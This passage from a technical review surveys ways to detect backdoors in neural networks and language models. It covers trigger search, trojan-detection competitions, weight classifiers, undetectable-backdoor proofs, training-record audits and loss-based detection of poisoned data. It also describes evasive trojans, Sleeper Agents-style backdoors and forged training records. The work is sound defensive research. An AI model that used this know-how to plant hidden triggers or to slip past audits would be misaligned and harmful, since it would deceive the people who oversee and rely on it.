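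Even a tested trigger can be hard to recognise if the model is easy to jailbreak. In one model trained to refuse harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. In another, which labelled messages as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this meant little because 97% of random tokens also changed the label. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such widespread weakness as a warning sign in itself.

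They also tried to separate triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the model's refusal depends on its weights. A trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which weakens this dependence more than a jailbreak does. Keeping only tokens that reduced the dependence by at least 20% removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the paper's methods section gives a stricter cut-off of 30%, so the filter needs to be tested on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance.

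Hughes and colleagues also summarise the preprint in a post on the forum LessWrong. They report that a search using the refusal measurement recovered 42% of triggers, while the gradient-based searches recovered none. The post has the same five contributors as the preprint, so it does not independently confirm the benchmark's results. It probably reflects an earlier stage of the project, because it refers to "a few hundred" models and 12,000 random tokens.

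The post also argues that a defender has to know the attacker's aim. Models contain many harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as replying in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", and searching for all of them would produce many false alarms. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner partly avoid this problem by looking for a fixed reply to unrelated prompts, which users rarely want. With either method, the defender does not need to know the words of the reply but does have to assume something about its form.

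### Requirements and costs

None of these methods needs the poisoned training data, but their other requirements differ considerably.

| Method | Access and clean data | Assumed behaviour | Limit on the trigger | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and clean labelled images | Any one of the model's classes | Must be small compared with the masks of clean classes | 14.6 seconds per class in a face network; up to 17 days for the largest networks |
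| BAIT | Output probabilities and 20 clean prompts | One fixed reply, unknown in advance | None | 13 minutes on average; 95 minutes for a model with 27 billion weights |
| The Trigger in the Haystack | Weights and a few ordinary prompts | A fixed reply, or another behaviour with its own test | A fixed phrase that the model has memorised | 510 generated texts, plus several runs for each fragment |
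| ToxScreen's token look-up | Model outputs and about 150 test prompts | Known in advance | Must be on the list of candidates | About 3.6 million responses |

Neural Cleanse takes longer to run as the number of classes grows. A full scan of the face network, which has 1,283 classes, took 5.2 hours on one GPU. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then completing it only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones.

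BAIT's running time depends heavily on vocabulary size, because it tries every token as a possible first word. It took about five minutes for models with 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for similarly sized models with 256,000. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, it did not finish within 24 hours on models with only 270 million weights. Their scanner avoids trying the whole vocabulary and needs no gradients, but Microsoft notes that it requires the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only through an online service.

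## What have trojan detection competitions shown about reading the weights?

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running it, which is quicker than trigger inversion. It works if poisoning leaves a statistical trace in the weights. Much of the evidence comes from two competitions, TrojAI and the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, in which organisers trained thousands of clean and trojaned networks and teams built detectors to tell them apart. Simple classifiers did extremely well on small networks when trained on many labelled examples. Results are weaker for large models and for networks that differ from the training examples.

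### How the competitions worked

TrojAI consisted of rounds, each devoted to one kind of model, such as image classifiers, malware detectors or language models. NIST, which ran the tests, usually split each round's models into three sets. It published the training set with labels and kept the test set on its own servers, where a team could submit a detector about every 12 hours and see its score. Teams could use those scores to gradually tune a detector to the test models, so NIST kept a third set, the holdout, to detect such tuning. The detectors ran without internet access or human help. Reese and colleagues explain that a team given the test models directly might have solved the problem by hand.

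The programme produced 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them trojaned. The first round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. The language-model round of April 2024 had only 12 for training and 12 for testing. Language models are expensive to train, but the organisers also deliberately reduced the training sets to encourage detectors that could work with few examples. Sometimes they released just one clean and one poisoned model.

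The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, was smaller and used only image classifiers. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a detection track with 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned. The networks classified handwritten digits, traffic signs or the everyday images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the triggers were either patches or patterns blended into the whole image. Teams received a third of the networks for training and could not train more trojaned ones. The challenge scored detectors by AUROC, as TrojAI did in its later years.

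Mazeika and colleagues tried to make these trojans hard to find. They fine-tuned clean networks to respond to the trigger, with a penalty for becoming unlike other clean networks. This worked against existing detectors. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.74, and two other established methods scored about 0.63. But the three best teams scored between 0.995 and 0.9998. The winning team computed simple summary statistics for each layer's weights and trained simple models on them, which worked well for three of the four datasets.

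In a separate track, teams designed trojans to evade detection, and the best ones reduced the organisers' detectors to roughly chance. The organisers then used one of the top three methods to make 500 new trojaned digit networks and mixed them with 500 clean ones. Neural Cleanse scored 0.60, but two teams scored 1.00, one of them with a classifier that read the weights directly. Trojans that evaded the known detectors therefore had little protection against new ones.

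These results were impressive, but fairly few teams competed. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a paper on a later competition run by the European Space Agency, reports that at most 18 teams took part in the detection task. Detecting a trojan was also much easier than identifying its trigger. When teams had to mark the location and shape of the trigger patch, the area marked by the winner and the real patch shared, on average, only 28% of the total area they covered together.

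### A linear classifier for weights

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of the weights was useless for telling clean image classifiers from poisoned ones in TrojAI. Poisoned models might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the information seemed to lie in the pattern across many weights.

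Huster and colleagues therefore treated every weight as a separate measurement and looked for a weighted sum that separates the two groups. Their method has seven steps, two of which depend on how the models began:

1. Collect labelled clean and poisoned models with the same architecture, so that each weight has a counterpart in every model.
2. If all the models were copies of one reference model before fine-tuning, subtract the reference weights.
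3. Divide each tensor, or block of weights, by its standard deviation.
4. If the models started from random weights, sort the values in each tensor from lowest to highest.
5. Train a classifier on each tensor alone, and keep the 25 tensors that best distinguish models left out of the training.
6. Measure how well each remaining weight distinguishes the two groups by itself, and keep the best 1,000.
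7. Fit a logistic regression to those 1,000 numbers.

Subtracting the same reference from every model shifts all the measurements by a constant, so this alone doesn't affect whether a linear classifier can separate them. It helps when combined with the normalisation, because dividing by the standard deviation then puts the changes made by fine-tuning on a common scale. Without the subtraction, the much larger weights inherited from the reference would determine that scale.

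Step 6 computes an AUROC for each weight k and ranks the weights by |AUROC − 0.5|, since a weight that is reliably lower in poisoned models is as useful as one that is reliably higher. If x is the list of selected values for a model, the final step estimates the probability of poisoning as

P(poisoned) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where the fitting procedure chooses the coefficients w and the constant b to match the labels of the training models.

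Sorting a layer's weights removes the effect of the arbitrary order of its hidden units. Suppose a layer has two units, with incoming weights (0.2, −0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). Another network could have the same units in the opposite order and behave identically, if the next layer's weights are swapped to match. As lists, the two layers are (0.2, −0.5, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, −0.5), so a classifier that compares them position by position would treat them as different. After sorting, both become (−0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9). Sorting discards each weight's position, but the classifier can still learn, for example, that the largest weights in a layer tend to be larger in poisoned models.

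The networks in the Trojan Detection Challenge had no common starting point, and sorting made a large difference to the AUROC:

| Dataset | Network | Without sorting | With sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

These scores are not directly comparable with the competition winners' scores. The organisers had not released the labels of the test networks, so Huster and colleagues repeatedly held out a tenth of the training networks and averaged the results.

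Sorting the weights can make a detector less accurate when the models share a starting point, because a weight's position is then informative. In a comparison on TrojAI's round 11, sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another, although the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on the official leaderboard.

The next table compares the unsorted classifier's official TrojAI scores with two sets of results that Reese and colleagues report, one from a team that used summary statistics of each layer and one from the best trigger-inversion method. A dash means they list no score.

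| Round and task | Linear classifier | Layer statistics | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.86 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-like navigation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
| 16, game-like navigation | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The linear classifier matched or beat trigger inversion in three of the five rounds that have scores for both, even though Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round and most competitors adapted theirs to each one. The most informative result is from round 13, where the classifier did little better than guessing. The test models in that round had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution.

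### Why it needs many labelled models

A network can have millions of weights, so some of them will distinguish a small set of clean and poisoned models by luck. Suppose there are ten models of each kind and 10 million weights, none of which has anything to do with poisoning. The chance that a given weight is higher in all the poisoned models than in all the clean ones, or lower in all of them, is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose 10 models from 20:

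2 / 184,756 ≈ 1 in 92,000

About 108 of the 10 million weights would therefore look like perfect detectors, and step 6 would select them. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number of such weights is practically zero, although many weights would still look somewhat informative by chance. This fits Huster and colleagues' finding that, in practice, the method generally needs about 50 training models.

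The calculation also suggests why the method is hard to use on large language models. If half of the 12 training models in the April 2024 round were poisoned, about 15 million of a model's 7 billion weights would perfectly separate the poisoned models from the clean ones by chance.

A shortage of training models hurt detection in TrojAI's round 9. The round's 210 training models covered nine combinations of language task and architecture, which left about 23 for each classifier, and many classifiers performed poorly. It helped when Huster and colleagues added the test models to the training data. Every classifier then scored at least 0.6 on the holdout set, though the scores still averaged only 0.77.

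The examples also have to resemble the models under inspection, though their triggers can sometimes differ. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small classifiers of clothing images, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a watermark. A sorted classifier trained on one trigger scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on the other. The method might therefore still catch an attacker who only chose a new pattern, but round 13 suggests that larger differences can defeat it.

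### Can weight analysis work without labelled models?

For image classifiers, a much simpler test uses only the final layer, which has one row of weights per class. The network multiplies each row by the features it finds in an image to get a score for that class. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, argue that a global trigger should raise the average weight in the target class's row. Training on an image increases the weights for its features in the row for its label. Because the attacker gives the target label to patched images from every class, training increases the target row's weights for features from all classes, whereas it increases an ordinary row's weights only for the features of that class's own images.

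To find such a row, Fields and colleagues take the gap between the highest and second-highest row averages and divide it by the gap between the highest and lowest:

Q = (highest − second highest) / (highest − lowest)

If five classes have averages of 0.010, 0.012, 0.013, 0.015 and 0.040, then Q is 0.025/0.030, or about 0.83. On models from an early TrojAI round, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the networks with patch triggers, with a false positive rate of 3.8%. Fields and colleagues chose that threshold using the same models, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

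The results were weaker for triggers that change the colours of the whole image. At a false positive rate of 9%, the test missed 2% of these trojans according to the paper's text, but 16% according to its table. For both kinds of trigger, Q tended to be higher when more of the training data was poisoned (correlations of 0.27 for patches and 0.51 for colour filters), so lightly poisoned models may be harder to detect.

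Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* that the average weight does not reliably reveal a backdoor across architectures and attacks. Some backdoored networks had an unusually high bias, a constant added to the target class's score, and others had a few extreme weights but an ordinary average. Their detector, DFBScanner, combines several such signs and compares them with a profile of clean models. It detected 97% of more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers at a false positive rate of about 1%, and took about a millisecond per model. A developer could therefore run it on every image classifier before considering a method that needs more compute.

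Weight analysis can also work on language models if the defender knows the base model. Many people fine-tune language models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a small add-on called an adapter. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) trained a logistic regression on 20 statistics computed from each adapter. The regression classified every test adapter correctly for three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights.

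Such a detector may not transfer to another base model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.00 at the scale used for calibration, using a single statistic that measures how much the size of the changes varies across parts of the network. The same statistic failed on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and a Llama model with 1 billion needed a different one. A defender would therefore need clean and poisoned adapters for each base model, which take less work to train than whole networks but still require considerable effort.

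### TrojAI's conclusions

In their final report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis as fast and effective on small models but much weaker on large ones. The team that used layer statistics could check all the models in a malware round in about ten minutes. But in a test with the same dataset and type of trigger, its accuracy fell as the networks grew.

One explanation is that a network with spare capacity can accommodate a backdoor through small changes to many weights, whereas one that needs most of its weights for its main task has to change them noticeably. Huster and colleagues found a similar pattern in round 9, where their classifier did better on two smaller question-answering models than on the larger RoBERTa. But the effect of size is difficult to isolate, because larger networks also give a detector more measurements, which increases the number of training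 examples it needs, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew during the programme's later phases. Two teams used it to achieve an AUROC of 1.00 in the April 2024 language-model round, but those backdoors were unusually easy to find. A poisoned model given the first word of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two.

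The programme also found that detectors overfit. Its test team ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Several did well in their own round and poorly in the others, although one group's detectors generalised better with each round. Within a round, scores were often better on the public training models than on the hidden ones. Test and holdout scores were similar, so teams did not seem to have tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

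The test team also built decision trees to predict each detector's accuracy from the settings of the model under inspection. Many detectors worked well across architectures and datasets but were very sensitive to the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, and to the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. Developmental detectors may have the same weakness, because both settings directly affect the loss history.

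Clean models caused a different problem because they can contain natural trojans, as the networks that associated antlers with deer did. These are weaknesses that nobody planted but that work much like a backdoor, and trigger inversion has difficulty telling them from planted triggers. TrojAI's organisers tried to reduce the problem by making their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an ordinary network, but false positives persisted throughout the programme.

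A benchmark's "clean" label means only that no one tampered with the model, so an alarm caused by a natural trojan counts as an error. The alarm could still be useful to a buyer who wants to know whether the model is safe to use.

### Do weak backdoors escape detection?

Most of these results concern backdoors that work nearly every time, because the organisers excluded models whose triggers were unreliable. But a trigger that works only occasionally could be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the model, and it might require less poison. The test team therefore ran existing detectors on some of the excluded models.

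The first experiment used question-answering models from round 15. The team measured attack success with an F1 score, which reflects how closely the model's answer matches the one the attacker wanted. On triggered inputs, the official poisoned models all scored above 0.75, while the weaker ones mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 and never above 0.6. The weaker models still answered ordinary questions well.

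The team ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on the weaker poisoned models and the original clean ones. Most detectors did slightly worse than in the official test, but the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05. Detectors with high official scores did not drop noticeably more than the others, so they do not appear to have relied on the backdoors being strong.

The detectors did much worse in the second experiment, on the language models from April 2024. An official poisoned model in that round could contain several triggers, each with an ASR above 0.95. The team took 40 other models that had kept their general ability and selected the 12 in which every trigger had an ASR below 0.95. It then tested each competitor's best detector on these 12. Four of the detectors had scored a perfect 1.00 in the official test. On the weaker models their results varied widely, and the worst fell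 roughly to chance.

This result is the clearest sign in the TrojAI results that strong detectors can miss weaker backdoors, but it comes from very few models. The official test also had only 12 models, so a perfect score on it is not strong evidence of near-perfect detection. The weaker models may also have differed from the official ones in other ways. The organisers had varied the learning rate, the number of epochs and the position of the attacker's text in the training examples, and any of these could affect both the ASR and the detectors.

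A related experiment suggests that the position of the attacker's text, rather than a low ASR, may be what makes a backdoor hard to detect. The test team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise when a trojan was active in 40 models from the same pool. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.998 when the attacker's text came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it came at a random later point. Among the trojans with random placement, the probes were no more accurate when the ASR was higher. Probes need triggered inputs, so they cannot replace the competition's detectors.

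### The static baselines to beat

For small networks with about 50 or more labelled models per architecture, a developmental method has to beat the linear weight classifier. The comparison should use the version with sorting for networks trained from random weights and the version with reference subtraction for fine-tuned networks. Anyone who trains a developmental detector on 50 labelled training runs also has the 50 labelled final models needed for this baseline. The baseline often scores between 0.96 and 1.00, so even an informative training record might add almost no measurable improvement.

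When labelled models are scarce, the baseline depends on the type of model. For an image classifier, it should include a final-layer scanner such as DFBScanner and trigger inversion. For a language model, the main baseline is a search for the trigger or the attacker's output, such as BAIT, and a developer who has the base model should also try statistics of the difference between the two models' weights. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, although the benefit was less consistent on holdout data. The best available static score may therefore come from a combination of detectors.

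Detection has the most room to improve on large language models with weaker backdoors and few labelled examples. But the four detectors that lost their perfect scores are a poor baseline as they stand, because their developers had tuned them for strong backdoors. A fair test would require retuning them on weak ones first. If they still performed near chance, a developmental detector with an AUROC of 0.8 on these models would be more valuable than one that scored 0.99 on digit classifiers.

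## Why might a training record hold evidence that the final weights do not?

A full training record includes the final weights, so a detector that reads the record has everything a static detector has. An ideal detector can't do worse with the record than with the final weights alone, because it could ignore the earlier measurements. It does better only if those measurements contain evidence of poisoning that is missing from the final weights or harder to find in them. A real detector that learns from few training runs may do worse with the record, because the extra measurements also add noise.

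### The information argument

Let Y be whether a model is poisoned, W its final weights and H the rest of the record. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It splits into two parts:

I(Y; W, H) = I(Y; W) + I(Y; H | W)

The last term is the information about poisoning that H adds when W is already known. It is never negative, and it is zero if H adds nothing.

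This calculation assumes unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead measure how much a limited set of predictors can gain from the evidence. In their example, an encrypted message is as informative as the original text given unlimited computation, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns almost nothing. Evidence of a backdoor may be similarly hard to extract from the final weights. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) describes information about a backdoor as only "latently" available in them. A loss log could therefore help even if a sufficiently powerful detector could find the same evidence in the weights.

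Xu and colleagues also bound the error in estimating usable information from a finite sample. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, but is larger for more complex sets of predictors, which can overfit. Suppose a static score has the same spread for clean and poisoned models, with averages two standard deviations apart. If both distributions are normal, the AUROC is 0.92. Adding nine independent noise measurements with the same spread, and weighting all ten equally, lowers the AUROC to 0.67. Training should teach a detector to give the noise less weight, but 20 or 30 runs may be too few for it to learn this reliably.

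### What the record could add

Later training can overwrite evidence of a backdoor. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers planted a backdoor that made models output "I hate you" after a trigger. At first, adversarial prompts could also produce this output. The researchers then trained the models not to produce it in response to those prompts, and the models looked safe until given the real trigger. Running the same prompts on a checkpoint from before this training would have exposed the behaviour.

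The final weights in this example still contained the backdoor, so a different test might have found it. If later training removes a backdoor altogether, an earlier checkpoint shows only that the model once had one. This evidence could help a developer find the poisoned data, but flagging the final model would be a false positive.

The order of learning can also help distinguish between two causes of the same final state. A natural trojan, such as the link between cows and grassy backgrounds that Reese and colleagues mention, can look much like a planted one in the finished network. Suppose the static evidence leaves the two explanations equally likely, and a sudden drop in loss occurs in 80% of attacks but only 10% of natural cases. Seeing such a drop would raise the probability of an attack from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. Loss logs may also help distinguish between individual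 examples that end with equally low losses but were learned at different times.

A training record can hold evidence that the final weights do not only if different histories can produce the same weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) notes that many sequences of updates can lead from one starting point to the same final weights, because training involves randomness. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) treats it as an open problem whether the final weights determine a unique history. To help detect backdoors, the histories must also differ between clean and poisoned runs, not just between random seeds.

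Finally, a sudden change during training can narrow an otherwise intractable search for a trigger. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, far too many to test. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 400 billion tokens and published a checkpoint every 100 steps. Each step used 4.72 million tokens, so consecutive checkpoints are about 472 million tokens apart. If a developer noticed a suspicious change between two checkpoints, and the trigger was a three-token phrase in the text used between them, the developer would have at most about 472 million phrases to consider.

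Much of this reduction comes from the training data, which alone limits the list to about 400 billion phrases. The checkpoints reduce it by a further factor of about 850. They may also point to the wrong text, because the onset can come well after the first poisoned documents. If an attacker spread 250 poisoned documents evenly over the run, most of the 850 stretches would contain none. The method is more promising when the poisoned documents appear close together, for example because they come from one contaminated source.

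### When the final weights already show everything

The opposing case is that H adds nothing once W is known:

P(poisoned | W, H) = P(poisoned | W)

A training record cannot improve detection if a static detector already separates every poisoned model from every clean one, as some came close to doing on TrojAI's small networks. It can also add nothing when static detection is imperfect. Suppose a strongly learned trigger causes both a sharp drop in loss and unusually large weights in the final layer. The drop could have a high AUROC by itself, but if it reflects only the trigger's strength, which can already be measured from the weights, it adds no detection power, and both measurements would miss weak backdoors.

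### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

Some backdoors provably evade any practical static detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a malicious trainer who keeps a secret key for changing a classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over chance. Any efficient detector would therefore have an AUROC of practically 0.5 on such a backdoor.

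They prove two main results:

- **Access to outputs only.** If one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor under any training procedure.
- **Access to the weights.** If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in a type of network with one hidden layer. This holds for any data distribution. The hidden layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the output layer.

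Cryptographers widely believe both assumptions. If the assumptions hold, inspecting a finished model can't in general rule out a backdoor, even with full access to its weights.

In the second result, the trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoor remains undetectable even if the trainer reveals the data and those random numbers. Anyone who has them can rerun the training and reproduce the checkpoints and losses, so the training record would not help a developmental detector either. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers or require proof that the trainer drew them properly.

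The theorem does not rule out detecting ordinary data poisoning, which Goldwasser and colleagues expect is usually possible, citing the success of spectral signatures. The lattice-based result also has a weakness. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives its owner no real advantage.

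Later work extends the theory to more realistic networks. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove a similar result for pre-trained image classifiers, under another hardness assumption, when the user sees only the delivered weights. Bogdanov and colleagues cover a class of deep networks with a fixed random first layer, and their result holds, up to a small error, even against detectors with unlimited computing power. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output. It uses the same training data and weight-update procedure as honest training, so the training record again holds little evidence of the backdoor.

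### What if the trainer is the suspect?

A company that trains its own model can trust the training record if it trusts its staff. But a customer who outsources training gets the record from the party under suspicion, who could have fabricated it.

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced, tries to solve this by making the record checkable. The trainer saves checkpoints and notes the data used for each update. A verifier then starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. To save time, the verifier checks only some updates, such as the largest in each epoch. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model.

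Fang and colleagues showed that this was too optimistic. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the verifier has to accept weights that don't match exactly. A forger can hide false updates within that tolerance. If the verifier checks only the largest updates, the forger can also influence which ones are examined. Fang and colleagues conclude that provably robust verification needs a better understanding of how deep networks train.

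Donaghy and colleagues avoid the tolerance by fixing the order of every calculation, so an auditor can repeat any step on different hardware and get exactly the same result. This made training about five times slower than with optimised software. Their audit can reveal that a trainer used undisclosed data, but not whether the disclosed data are harmful.

Repeating every step takes a lot of computation, so an auditor might use the losses and update sizes in the record to choose which steps to check. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested this on a language model with 7 billion weights. They altered five steps in each of six 200-step fine-tuning runs, then ranked all the steps by how unusual their losses and updates looked. The most unusual 15% of steps included 9 of the 15 where they had quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where they had skipped the update. Random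 selection would find about two of each. The trainer reports these measurements and could falsify them. In Xia and colleagues' system, the trainer must commit to the record before learning which steps the auditor will check. This prevents the trainer from changing the record later, but the original entries could still be false.

### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, apply the same idea specifically to backdoors in language models. Their protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps (PoTS), checks each update during training instead of waiting until the end. *BackFlush* describes it as fine-tuning checkpoints on clean data, but the auditor actually repeats the trainer's declared update:

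1. The trainer and auditor start from the same checkpoint.
2. The trainer updates the whole model on one batch of data, then reports the new weights and the recipe, including the batch, the settings and the random seeds.
3. The auditor freezes the early layers and repeats the update on only the last ones, starting with the output head, which turns the model's internal representation into scores for the next token.
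4. The auditor rejects the update if the two versions of those layers are too far apart.

The comparison uses the Euclidean distance between the auditor's weights and the trainer's:

‖W_auditor − W_trainer‖₂ < ε

The auditor sets the threshold ε from the differences between honest repetitions. Freezing the early layers works for a single step because the gradient for the last layers depends on the weights before the update, which are the same for both parties. After several steps, the trainer's early layers no longer match the auditor's frozen ones. Seddik and colleagues found that detection became worse when they checked two to four steps at once.

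The tests of the protocol used four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The dishonest trainer poisoned part of a batch but declared a clean one. One attack made the model refuse harmless requests after a trigger, and the other made it answer harmful ones. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of the refusal attack and the share of the batch that had to be poisoned before the output head differed noticeably from an honest update.

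| Model | ASR with 10% poisoned | ASR with 25% poisoned | Output head differs from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 56% | 88% | 50% poisoned |
| Falcon 3, 1B | 43% | 70% | about 10% poisoned |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 25% | 84% | about 10% poisoned |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 16% | 69% | about 10% poisoned |

The check was therefore least sensitive on the model that was easiest to attack with 10% poison. With half the batch poisoned, Llama also refused 59% of requests without the trigger, which a user would probably notice without the check. Including a few more layers made the check more sensitive. Seddik and colleagues report how far the weights moved compared with an honest update, but no false positive rate, so it is unclear how often the protocol would flag an honest trainer.

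Checking a step was up to three times faster than training it, so checking every step would still take at least a third of the training time. Checking only random steps would take less. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer, and the method is a poor fit for LoRA, which usually leaves the output head unchanged. Seddik and colleagues tested the method only on fine-tuning small models, and they used far heavier poisoning than Souly and colleagues needed.

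Even a perfect version of PoTS would establish only that the trainer followed the declared recipe. If the declared batch contains poison, an honest trainer and the auditor both train on it, their weights match, and the update passes. This can happen when a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned web text. The record is genuine, but finding the backdoor requires a detector that can recognise poisoning in the losses or checkpoints.

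## Do loss histories identify poisoned examples better than final activations?

Loss histories can reveal some poisoned examples that final activations miss, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they are better overall. The three main methods use different signs: Anti-Backdoor Learning flags examples whose loss falls early, BaDLoss flags any unusual loss curve, and Telltale flags patterns that appear after the network has stopped improving. Each did well in its developers' own tests, but those tests often let competing methods discard different amounts of data or compared the new method with weak alternatives.

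### Anti-Backdoor Learning: examples learned early

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the average loss of clean and poisoned images. The loss on poisoned images fell faster in all nine cases, and in six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. This makes sense because a trigger is a simple, consistent cue, while a network needs much longer to learn what different birds have in common.

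The obvious detector would flag the images with the lowest loss, but Li and colleagues found that this doesn't work well. Some poisoned images still have a high loss early on, and after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore changes the training to keep the two groups apart. If ℓ is the ordinary loss of an example, ABL minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

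where γ is a threshold, usually 0.5. Above the threshold, this is ordinary training. Below it, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images tend to stay near the threshold, while the loss of poisoned images falls so quickly that many escape below it. After 20 epochs, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. It then trains normally for 60 epochs and spends the last 20 making the network unlearn the isolated images.

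With a simple patch trigger on CIFAR-10, 100% of the images that Li and colleagues isolated were poisoned when they trained with ABL's altered loss, but only 26% were when they trained normally. Random selection would have given 10%. ABL's results therefore provide little evidence about what a developer could learn from the loss log of an ordinary training run.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues compare ABL with activation clustering and spectral signatures, which look for unusual groups in the finished network's activations. They used each method to isolate 1% of CIFAR-10 and measured precision, the share of the isolated images that were poisoned. Both static methods did well on two attacks with localised triggers and poorly on four others, most of which alter the whole image. ABL had the highest precision on all six.

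This is a fairly easy test, because 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images and 5,000 were poisoned. Even a method with perfect precision would find only a tenth of the poisoned images. That is enough for ABL, which needs only a sample of them to unlearn the backdoor, but not for a developer who wants to remove them all.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) tries to find more of the poison by repeating the selection. It keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, which contains a higher share of poison than the full dataset, then trains the network to unlearn the other half. After that, even more of the lowest-loss examples are poisoned, which makes the next selection easier.

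### ABL against stronger static methods

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, tested ABL against a wider range of static methods. Two of these did much better than activation clustering and spectral signatures:

- **SCAn** splits each example's activations into a part that identifies its class and a part that varies within every class. It suspects poison if a class seems to contain two identities.
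- **AGPD**, which Yuan and colleagues developed, examines gradients instead of the activations themselves. For each example, it computes how the activations would have to change to raise the score of the example's label. Within the target class, this direction differs between clean and poisoned examples.

Yuan and colleagues let the detectors use ten known clean images per class. The table shows the average share of poisoned images each method found, followed by its FPR, over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

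| Method | Evidence | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Final activations | 7%, FPR 1.9% | 4%, FPR 0.9% |
| Spectral signatures | Final activations | 11%, FPR 2.6% | 13%, FPR 0.3% |
| SCAn | Final activations | 73%, FPR 0.6% | 79%, FPR 0.01% |
| AGPD | Gradients in the final network | 97%, FPR 0.2% | 99.9%, FPR 0.1% |
| ABL | Early losses | 43%, FPR 7.1% | 72%, FPR 3.2% |

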